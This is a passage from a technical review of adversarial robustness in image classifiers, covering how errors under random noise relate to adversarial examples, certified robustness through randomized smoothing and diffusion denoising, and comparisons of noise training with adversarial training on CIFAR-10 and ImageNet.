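*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) studies perturbations that range between random noise and an adversarial attack. For each image, Rossolini takes the unit vector v in the direction of an attack of fixed length ε, adds c·v to Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and rescales the sum to length ε. At c = 0, the perturbation points in a random direction. As c grows, the perturbations concentrate around the attack. For each value of c, Rossolini measures how many of 256 such perturbations cause the network to misclassify the image.

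A flat boundary provides a useful comparison. Suppose it is at distance d and v points straight at it. While c is much smaller than √n, a perturbation's component towards the boundary is about ε(c + g)/√n, where g is a standard normal variable. The error rate is therefore approximately

Φ(c − d√n/ε).

At c = 0, this is the formula for Sutton and colleagues' setting, with k = ε/d. Each unit of c moves the threshold by one standard deviation, so a small bias toward the attack's direction can turn a negligible error rate into a high one. For example, if d√n/ε is 20, errors are practically impossible at c = 0 but occur half the time at c = 20. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, perturbations with c = 20 still make an angle of about 87 degrees with the attack.

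Rossolini uses a concentration of c = n^(1/4), just under 20 for these images, as a reference point. At that value, the images most easily misclassified under random noise still tend to be the most easily misclassified under the biased noise. The correlation weakens quickly at higher concentrations.

The main experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images and four pretrained networks: ResNet-50, WideResNet-101, VGG-16 and ViT-B, a vision transformer. On ResNet-50, PGD with 20 steps succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images at both L2 lengths tested, but at the reference concentration only 5% and 7% of the perturbations caused errors. FGSM succeeded on fewer images, 80% and 88%, but its directions gave higher error rates at the reference concentration, 12% and 20%. An attack that Rossolini designed to cause errors across the whole noisy distribution gave even higher error rates. On VGG-16, its error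 rates were 20% and 36%, compared with 6% and 8% for PGD.

The regions that PGD exploits are wide in angle, although random noise hardly ever lands in them. Rossolini describes them as "extremely narrow angular neighborhoods" and therefore concludes that success rates alone can mislead anyone who wants to know how a network behaves under random perturbations. But on ResNet-50, the average error rate around PGD's direction reached 25% at c = 68 for one L2 length and c = 56 for the other, and perturbations at those concentrations are still 80 to 82 degrees away from the attack. Similarly, the errors beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 0.14ε extend 82 degrees from the attack in every direction, yet there are so many dimensions that fewer than one random direction in 10⁶⁰⁰ reaches them.

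A single flat boundary does not explain why the attacks differ, though, because every attack that found the boundary's normal would have the same error rate at a given concentration. One plausible reason is that PGD raises the loss as far as it can at the full length ε, which may be many times the distance to the nearest error. It can then end deep inside the region of one class while the nearest boundary lies in another direction. FGSM follows the gradient at the clean image and may point more directly at the nearest boundary. If so, the half-space approximation works well near the image but is less accurate for attacks much longer than needed to cause an error.

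Rossolini also compared these error rates with the network's confidence on the unperturbed image. At a concentration of c = 5, where the noise is close to random, the images with high error rates were mostly low-confidence ones. Confidently classified images became vulnerable in large numbers only at concentrations of about 50 or more. Low confidence usually means that the scores of two classes are nearly equal, so the low-confidence images plausibly lie close to a boundary.

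### Noise accuracy as a check on defences

If trained networks roughly follow the half-space relation, a defence that really moves errors farther from an image should also lower the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues therefore propose test error in noise as a practical way to evaluate defences, since measuring it requires neither an attack nor gradients.

Ford and colleagues applied the measure to several published ImageNet defences that others had already shown to hide gradients without removing errors. Most of these defences process the image before the network classifies it, by rounding pixel values to fewer levels, compressing the image as a JPEG, replacing some pixels with nearby ones, smoothing the image, removing noise with a second network, or resizing and padding the image at random. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. For comparison, Ford and colleagues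 used a network trained with Gaussian augmentation. They argue that the defences' designers could have discovered the problem with this test.

For noisy images, the check can refute a claim of robustness. Suppose a defended classifier still mislabels 10% of one image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least 76% of those copies lie within 0.2 of an error. If an attack finds errors within that distance for only 20% of the copies, it has missed such errors for most of the other 80%. The inequality applies to the whole system, including any processing before the network, whether or not the system has usable gradients. If a defence makes random choices, the inequality applies once those choices are fixed.

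The calculation has to use each image's own error rate, because average accuracy on noisy test images does not show how the errors are distributed among the images. With an average error rate of 10%, the network could be misclassifying 10% of the noisy copies of every image, or all the copies of a tenth of the images and none of the rest.

For clean images, failing the check is a strong warning that a defence does not work, but it is not proof. A defence might change the shape of the boundary so that the nearest error moves farther from the image while the error rate under noise stays the same. One adversarially trained MNIST network did become more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise. Designers who claim this for their defence should be able to show that stronger attacks, including ones that do not use gradients, also fail to find nearby errors.

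Passing a noise test proves less than failing one. A lower error rate under noise means errors can be farther away, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance from either the noisy copies or the clean image. Even with a flat decision boundary, the distance grows slowly as the error rate falls, so the gain may be small.

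## How averaging over noise turns the relation into a guarantee

A network can be turned into a new classifier that labels an image by taking a vote among the network's labels for noisy copies of it. If the network's error rate on those copies is low, the new classifier is guaranteed to make no errors within the distance predicted for a half-space, whatever the shape of the network's boundary. The network itself can still make an error right next to the clean image.

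Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often to x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Lecuyer and colleagues first used such a vote as a provable defence, under the name PixelDP, and Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest guarantee provable from the vote shares alone.

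Suppose f gives the label A to noisy copies of x₀ with probability p_A, and gives no other label with probability above p_B. Then g returns A for every input closer to x₀ than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This distance is the certified radius. If there are only two classes and A is the correct one, then p_A = 1 − μ and p_B = μ. The normal distribution is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) = −Φ⁻¹(μ), and the formula becomes

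R = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With more classes, p_B is at most μ, so R is at least this large. When μ is below ½, the nearest error of g is therefore at least as far from the clean image as the half-space relation predicts from the errors of f.

For example, if σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the two-class radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. If the remaining 1% of noisy copies split evenly between two wrong labels, R rises to 0.61. The noise has a much larger L2 norm than either radius, about 14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 97 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

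### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose an adversary moves the image by a perturbation δ of length r, so the noisy copies are centred on x₀ + δ. The vote can go wrong only if at least half of these copies land in the base classifier's error set E. We know only that E has probability μ under noise centred on x₀, so we need the largest probability that such a set can have under the shifted noise.

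At a point x, the density of the shifted noise divided by the density of the original noise is

exp((δ·(x − x₀) − r²/2)/σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far x lies from x₀ in the direction of δ. Among error sets with probability μ under the original noise, the worst contains the points where the ratio is highest. These points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from x₀. Any other error set with the same μ replaces part of this half-space with an equally probable set of points outside it. The ratio is lower there, so the new set has a lower probability under the shifted noise. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test of which of two distributions produced a sample.

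Moving the image by δ brings it r closer to the boundary of the worst half-space. By the formula for a flat boundary, the error rate of f around the new position is therefore at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

As long as r is less than −σΦ⁻¹(μ), this is below ½, and the correct label keeps its majority.

The proof for several classes applies the same lemma twice. After the input moves a distance r, label A has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and any other label has a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two bounds are equal at r = R. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses bounds of this form to limit how far the probability of any label can rise or fall within a given distance.

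R is the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version predicts a different class once the perturbation is added.

### One formula, three statements

The isoperimetric inequality contains the same expression, Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ), but as a lower bound. Noise centred on x₀ + δ lands in E exactly when the same noise centred on x₀ lands in a copy of E shifted by −δ, and every point of that copy is within r of E. The shifted copy has probability at most equal to this expression, while the set of all points within r of E has at least that probability. Both bounds hold with equality when E is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ.

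This is why the same distance can be an upper limit in one theorem and a lower limit in another. In the table, μ is always the base classifier's error rate under noise and is below ½.

| Classifier | Starting point | Distance to the nearest error | Shape of the base classifier's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Clean image | Exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ) | Flat |
| Base | Noisy copy | Median at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) | Any |
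| Smoothed | Clean image | At least −σΦ⁻¹(μ) | Any |

If the base classifier f is linear with two classes, more than half of the noisy copies of any point stay on its side of the boundary, so the smoothed classifier g gives the same answers as f. The certified radius then equals the true distance to the boundary.

For a curved boundary, the base classifier f and the smoothed classifier g can differ greatly, and g's guarantee does not apply to f. The prediction of g at a point depends on f's predictions across the whole shell of noisy copies, and f's prediction at the point itself has no weight in the vote. In the earlier example of a ball of errors 0.05 from the image, g has a certified radius of more than 8 at σ = 0.1, but f still fails under a perturbation of 0.05. To have the guarantee, the system must run the vote every time it classifies an image.

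The certified radius can also be far smaller than the true distance for the smoothed classifier g. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input coordinate. Let σ = 1, let the image be at 0, and let f be wrong only between −0.4 and 0.4. Then f misclassifies the image itself but only 31% of its noisy copies, and the share is smaller around any other point. So g is correct everywhere, although its certified radius at 0 is only about 0.5.

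For a real network, the gap between the certified radius R and the true distance to the nearest error is harder to measure. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a method similar to PGD and found errors within 1.5R for 17% of the correctly classified and certified images, and within 2R for 53%. For the other 47%, either the nearest error is farther than 2R or the attack missed it.

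### What a finite sample can certify

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image and find the label A that the base classifier gives most often.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many receive the label A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
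4. If the limit is above ½, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be new. The procedure picked A because it was frequent in the first batch, so reusing that batch would tend to overstate A's probability.

The procedure sets p_B to its largest possible value, 1 minus the limit on p_A. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that the resulting radius is never larger than the one computed from the top two labels. The difference is usually small because most of the remaining copies tend to share a single wrong label, as Cohen and colleagues found. It is larger when the vote is widely split. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, the theorem guarantees a radius of 0.09, but the procedure abstains.

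In the earlier example with σ = 0.25, suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label A. The lower limit on p_A is then about 0.989, and the radius is 0.57 instead of 0.58. If only 1,000 copies are used and 990 receive the label A, the limit falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all N copies receive the label A, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, so the procedure cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ for any base classifier. The cap is 3.20σ for 10,000 copies and 4.35σ for a million.

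Drawing so many copies takes time. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a GPU. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 such images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares instead.

Classifying an image without a certificate takes much less time. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a vote among 100 copies. However, a vote among so few copies is often too close for the classifier to choose a class with confidence. At σ = 0.25, their classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can also choose a perturbation slightly shorter than R that brings the vote close to a tie. The classifier may then often abstain, although the certificate still rules out a wrong majority in an unlimited vote.

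### The price of a larger noise level

For a given p_A, the certified radius is proportional to σ. But stronger noise hides more of the image, so p_A falls as σ rises. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on certified accuracy using 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy at radius r is the percentage of images that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius above r. At r = 0, it is the accuracy on clean images.

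| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros occur because sampling caps the certified radius. At σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1. Increasing σ to 1 raises the cap to 3.8 but lowers accuracy on clean images by 23 percentage points.

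The 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was notable in 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. But the radius is small. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each pixel value by about a third of one step on the 256-step brightness scale. Ford and colleagues' altered images looked almost unchanged when the perturbation was shorter than 5. Certifying a radius of 5 with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ to be at least 1.3, and the base classifier would have to get nearly every copy right.

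The formula for R does not contain n, but higher resolution still helps somewhat because, as Cohen and colleagues show, larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. If we average each 4 × 4 block of pixels, a 224 × 224 image with σ = 0.5 becomes a 56 × 56 image with σ = 0.125. The larger image can therefore tolerate about four times the noise level, which allows a larger certified radius.

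The theorem holds however badly the base classifier f performs, but the radius is useful only if f correctly classifies most noisy copies of the image. Networks trained only on clean images usually don't, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their training images. As they point out, smoothing reduces adversarial robustness to an ordinary supervised learning problem. Lowering the error rate at a given σ increases the guaranteed radius.

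### Removing the noise first

Removing the noise before classifying the image can lower the error rate. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any base classifier f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The gain depends on how well the denoiser works. This first version had a certified accuracy of 33% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, compared with 49% for the network trained on noisy images.

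Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. They scaled the noisy image to match the model's training data, used the model to estimate the clean image in a single step, and passed the estimate to an ordinary classifier. A single step was faster and more accurate than the many small steps used to generate images. They suggest that each further step only destroys information about the original image, because it adds a little new noise.

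Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71% without any new training. Accuracy on clean images at the same noise level was 83%, compared with 67% in 2019. Both models were much larger than the 2019 network and had been trained on additional data, so denoising alone does not explain the gain.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes two later methods that refine the denoising step or what follows it. DensePure removes the noise in several steps and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels, while DiffSmooth adds a little noise to the denoised image and applies a second smoothed classifier.

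In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the classifier instead. The diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so its output differs from a clean photograph, and the difference grows with σ. They search for noise that makes these errors especially harmful and use the resulting images for fine-tuning.

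The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The first three rows use the best noise level for each radius. The last row is for the method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which chooses the noise level separately for each image.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
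| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 61% | 48% | 34% | 17% | – |

The figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues are the highest in every column, but they come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. Their lead at radius 0.5 is smaller than this error, but at radius 3 it is 16 points, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

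The number of noisy copies also affects the comparison at large radii. The 2019 results used 100,000 copies per image and the later ones 10,000. To certify a radius above 3 at σ = 1, the procedure allows about 100 errors among 100,000 copies but only 3 among 10,000. The later methods might therefore certify more images at radius 3 with a larger sample.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43% in 2019. Carlini and colleagues later reached 66% after fine-tuning their classifier, and Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 63% with a smaller network. At radius 1, accuracy was 22% in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues later reached 36%, while Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 47%.

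### A noise level for each image

The best σ varies from image to image, since some images remain recognisable under much stronger noise than others. But choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the guarantee, because the proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, and a perturbation could change the chosen σ.

Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives if σ stays constant within a ball around the image. Their proof uses another form of Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which states that at a fixed σ, moving an image by a distance r changes its half-space prediction by at most r. The prediction is zero where the vote is tied, so an adversary must move the image by at least its original prediction to reach a tie. The proof does not depend on the noise level outside the ball.

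To keep σ constant, they smooth the choice of noise level too. A second network is run on noisy copies of the image to choose one of a few permitted levels by vote, and this vote has its own certified radius. The classifier then uses the chosen level for its own vote. The final guarantee covers the smaller of the two radii. Each vote is allotted half of the 0.1% failure probability, so the combined confidence is still 99.9%. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

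On ImageNet, choosing between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 for each image gave a certified accuracy of 48% at radius 1, compared with 41% for an earlier method that also adapts σ to each image. Sun and colleagues report this as a 17.1% advantage, which is a relative figure. At every radius they list, some fixed σ still did better. With the classifier of Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 gave 64% at radius 0.5 and 52% at radius 1, and σ = 1 gave 24% at radius 2. However, the fixed σ = 0.5 certified nothing at radius 2, and the fixed σ = 1 had only 56% accuracy on clean images. The adaptive classifier had 74% accuracy on clean images and certified 17% at radius 2.

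## Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training compared

Gaussian augmentation lowers the average loss over noisy copies of a training image, while adversarial training lowers the highest loss that an attack can find using perturbations no longer than ε. Both aims require moving the decision boundary away from the image when the boundary is flat and σ is fixed, but the two methods can produce quite different networks when the boundary is curved and the number of noisy copies is limited.

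### What each objective penalises

Let ℓ(x) be the network's loss at the input x, with the label held fixed. For a short perturbation r,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H is its Hessian, the n × n matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over Gaussian noise z cancels the term g·z, since z and −z are equally likely. The average of zᵀHz is σ² times the trace of H, which is the sum of the second derivatives along all n coordinates. The average loss under noise is therefore about

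ℓ(x) + (σ²/2)·tr H,

and the highest loss within distance ε is about

ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖.

Bishop (1995) derived the noise penalty for squared loss in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. If f is the network's output and y the target, the trace of the Hessian of ½(f − y)² is ‖∇f‖² plus a term proportional to f − y. To leading order, that term averages to zero once the network fits the average target at each input. This leaves a penalty on the squared gradient of the output, so training on weak noise favours outputs that change slowly with the input.

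Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, let F be the score of the correct label minus the score of the other, and s = 1/(1 + e^F) the probability of the wrong label. If F is linear with gradient w, then

‖g‖ = s‖w‖ and tr H = s(1 − s)‖w‖².

For a correctly classified image, both penalties shrink when F grows and ‖w‖ stays the same. The distance to the boundary is F/‖w‖, so both penalties push the boundary away from the image.

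The expansions are accurate only for very weak perturbations. Suppose such a classifier is 99.9% sure of the correct label, so its loss at the image is 0.001, and the boundary is 0.23 from the image. With noise at σ = 0.1, the expansion gives an average loss of 0.0055, but the exact average is 0.034. For an adversarial perturbation of length 0.1, the expansion gives 0.004, but the exact loss is 0.020. Both estimates are too low because the loss grows almost exponentially on the way to the boundary. The noise, with a typical length of 5.5, raises the loss about as much as an adversarial perturbation of length 0.12.

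### Where they part

The trace sums the curvature of the loss over all directions, so the noise penalty is the same for a loss with curvature 30 in one direction as for a loss with curvature 0.01 in each of 3,000 directions. If the gradient is zero, an adversary who can move the image by 0.5 can raise the first loss by 3.75 and the second by about 0.001.

The shape of the boundary can cause a similar divergence. If the bowl-shaped boundary described earlier bends slightly away from the image, errors under noise become far rarer, but the nearest error stays where it is. This change reduces the training loss under Gaussian augmentation, but adversarial training with a large enough ε still finds the same error.

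Adversarial training can also leave errors that noise training would correct. It controls the loss only within ε of each image, and ε is usually much smaller than the typical length of the noise. Whether it improves accuracy under noise therefore depends on how the network behaves outside the region that the attack searched. The adversarially trained MNIST network mentioned earlier behaved badly there. Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

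This network apparently compares pixel values with a threshold, which cancels small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels. Thresholding fails against strong noise, which pushes some pixels across the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, noise at σ = 0.3 would do this to about 37 of the 784 pixels in a purely black-and-white digit.

### Few noisy copies reach the boundary

Even where the two objectives agree, random noise provides little information about a boundary several σ away. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data with fresh noise each time, so each network trained on 200 noisy copies of each image. For a flat boundary at distance d, the expected number of misclassified copies is 200·Φ(−d/σ), which falls below one when d exceeds about 2.6σ.

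Beyond that distance, errors quickly become too rare to learn from. At d = 5σ, all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together would produce about three misclassified copies during all of training. Errors are even rarer if σ is drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum, as Ford and colleagues did, and the expected number per image falls below one at a distance of about 1.85 times the maximum σ. By contrast, an attack that follows the gradient can reach a flat boundary anywhere within ε on every pass.

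The network also learns from copies that it classifies correctly, because cross-entropy changes F in proportion to s, the probability of the wrong label, and s grows before a copy reaches the boundary. In the linear example above, only about 1% of the noisy copies are errors, and the other 99% contribute more than half of the average loss. But if the boundary moves from 0.23 to 0.5 and ‖w‖ stays the same, the average loss under noise falls by a factor of more than a thousand, which leaves little loss to push the boundary further.

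### Two experiments with noise training

In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both raised the noise level at which the classifier misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, and increased the distance from the image to the nearest error that PGD found. Gaussian augmentation raised the noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. In separate tests with small perturbations measured by Lp norms (the family that includes L2), adversarial training did better, but Gaussian augmentation also helped.

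Networks trained on Gaussian noise still made many errors on noisy test images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 had 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. This gap grew with the noise, from 4 percentage points at σ = 0.00625 to 37 at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, noise did not widen the gap. At σ = 0.4, accuracy was 78.3% on noisy training images and 65.2% on noisy test images, a gap of 13 points, compared with 13.5 for the same network on clean images. A low error rate on noisy training images therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on noisy test images, at least for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

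Sutton and colleagues concluded that noise training hardly reduces vulnerability to attacks and lowers accuracy a lot. Their small two-class networks began with a layer that added fresh noise during training and did nothing afterwards. The noise was drawn uniformly from either the cube where each coordinate lies between −a and a, or a ball sized to give noise of the same typical length. They reported results for nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and called a correctly classified image attackable if their one-direction attack found a perturbation of length at most 5 that caused an error.

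The table shows their test results for noise drawn from the cube, averaged over the nine pairs. Each coordinate of this noise has a standard deviation of a/√3.

| Training noise | Standard deviation | Typical length | Accuracy on clean images | Attackable images | Mean attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.06 | 3.2 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.29 | 16 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
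| a = 1 | 0.58 | 32 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The results for noise from the ball were almost the same. At the strongest setting, the average accuracy was 85%, and 91% of correctly classified images were attackable.

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. An image counts as attackable whether its nearest error is at distance 0.2 or 2, so the modest gains that Ford and colleagues found would not change the share of attackable images. Moving a flat boundary beyond distance 5 would also require an error rate far below what noise training achieves, as in the earlier calculation for σ = 0.6.

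The mean attack length is more informative but hard to interpret. Sutton and colleagues point out that its rise with stronger noise may be a selection effect, because as accuracy falls, images close to the boundary become misclassified and drop out of the average. The fall from 0.91 to 0.51 under the weakest noise is also ambiguous. Noise training may have made the attack's single direction point closer to the nearest error, so that the attack overshot less.

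The noise and the networks differed too. Sutton and colleagues' strongest noise always had a length of about 32, so they never trained that network on nearly clean images, though they tested it on clean ones. Ford and colleagues included faint noise in training, with σ up to 0.4 for the networks they compared. On ImageNet, this reduced accuracy on clean images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Their CIFAR-10 network was a Wide ResNet, far larger than Sutton and colleagues' networks, which had about 1.3 million parameters.

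The training loss may also matter. Sutton and colleagues used squared error on a probability output, which makes the training signal on a correctly classified copy proportional to s²(1 − s). With cross-entropy, it is proportional to s. When s is 2%, the signal from squared error is about 25 times weaker. Squared error therefore gives very little influence to copies that approach the boundary without crossing it, which provide much of the information in noise training.

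Together, the two experiments suggest that noise training has a modest benefit. Ford and colleagues give stronger evidence that it increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because they measured that distance with PGD, a better attack. Sutton and colleagues show that, after noise training, a perturbation of length 5 can still cause most images to be misclassified, and that very strong noise can harm a small network.

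### Three kinds of flatness

In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training also greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, so that the network behaves almost linearly near the data. They then trained networks directly for low curvature, without adversarial examples, and reported robustness comparable to that from adversarial training.

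A quadratic approximation shows how upward curvature in the loss shortens the smallest adversarial perturbation. Suppose the gradient of the loss has length 1 and an error occurs once the loss has risen by 0.7. If the loss is linear, the adversary needs a perturbation of length 0.7. If the loss also curves upward along the gradient with a second derivative of 10, a length of 0.29 is enough. Training with weak Gaussian noise also penalises curvature, but only through the sum over all directions, so it does little to reduce high curvature in a few of them.

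Loss curvature is different from boundary curvature, which determines whether the half-space prediction holds. The linear classifier in the example above has a flat boundary, but its loss has a second derivative along w of 0.9 at the image and about 225 at the boundary, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the score. Lower loss curvature after adversarial training therefore does not prove that the boundary has become flatter.

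Flatness in weight space describes how slowly the loss changes when the network's weights change and the image stays the same. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this flatness gives robustness only in a small neighbourhood of an image. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

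### Between the average and the worst case

Some training methods keep the random perturbations but give more weight to the harmful ones. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an image as a failure only if the model misclassifies more than a small share ρ of its random perturbations. For other losses, they replace the maximum loss with the lowest level exceeded by at most a share ρ of the perturbations.

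This level is hard to minimise directly, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of the perturbations, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For each image, it draws a batch of random perturbations, finds the loss threshold that separates the worst ones from the rest, and updates the network using only those worst ones. This is ordinary noise training when ρ = 1, and it approaches training on the single worst perturbation as ρ approaches zero.

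By the half-space relation, requiring a flat decision boundary to be at least 0.5 from an image means setting the error rate ρ to about 3 in 10 million under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. A batch of a few dozen or a few hundred random perturbations cannot show whether an image's error rate is that low.

Robey and colleagues tested uniform noise that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. On CIFAR-10, their network had 93.8% accuracy on clean images but only 0.7% under PGD with the same limit on each pixel value. Adversarial training with PGD gave 84.4% on clean images and 47.1% under attack. Their network's low accuracy under attack is consistent with the geometry. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.018 per coordinate, and a flat boundary only 2.33 standard deviations away is far enough that 99% of noise samples don't cross it. An attack that uses the full limit on every coordinate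 has an L2 length of 1.74, or 96 standard deviations.

The same difference explains why tolerating most random perturbations reduces accuracy so little. Robey and colleagues study linear classifiers of two Gaussian classes, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of fixed radius. As in the linear regression result described earlier, the extra error shrinks like 1/√n for any fixed ρ above zero, because the required distance to the boundary shrinks by the same factor.

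In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) instead combined Gaussian noise with an adversarial attack. The attack shifts all the noisy copies of an image together to where the average prediction for the correct label is weakest, and the base classifier trains on the shifted copies. The shift makes more of the copies informative by moving them across the decision boundary. If a flat boundary lies 2.33σ from the image, only 1% of ordinary noisy copies cross it, but 37% do after a shift of 2σ towards it.

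The method reached 56% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' networks, which were trained with Gaussian noise but not adversarial examples.

### Does adversarial training make noise training unnecessary?

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven image datasets. It measured accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the average share of random perturbations under which a correctly classified test image keeps its label. This is one minus this report's noise error rate, averaged over those images.

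The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks. The random perturbations are uniform and change each pixel value by at most 0.03 or 0.12. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack is an alternative to PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under C&W | Robustness to noise, 0.03 | Robustness to noise, 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
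| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 49.5% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 46.5% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

AT-PR is a hybrid that runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region that contains only errors. C&W found an error for every image on the CVaR network, so that network's 33.5% under PGD is not evidence of robustness.

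Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random perturbations "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for methods designed for random perturbations alone. Their results support the first claim, since adversarial training gave more robustness to noise than noise training at every strength. The suggestion is less well supported, because it depends on which images the measure includes and how strong the training noise was.

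Probabilistic robustness excludes images that the network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training increases the number of these. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives a rough accuracy on noisy copies of all test images. For Gaussian noise at strength 0.08 on *PRBench*'s scale, this accuracy is 86% for the network trained on Gaussian noise and 81% for the adversarially trained one. At strength 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 77% compared with 66%. *PRBench* reports only random-perturbation scores for the network trained on Gaussian noise, so its results don't show whether that training also helped against attacks.

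The choice of images also explains why Robey and colleagues appear to contradict *PRBench*. They report that 88.6% of all test images were classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations after CVaR training, compared with 82.3% after adversarial training. Dividing each figure by the network's clean accuracy gives about 94% for CVaR training and 98% for adversarial training, which puts adversarial training ahead, as in *PRBench*.

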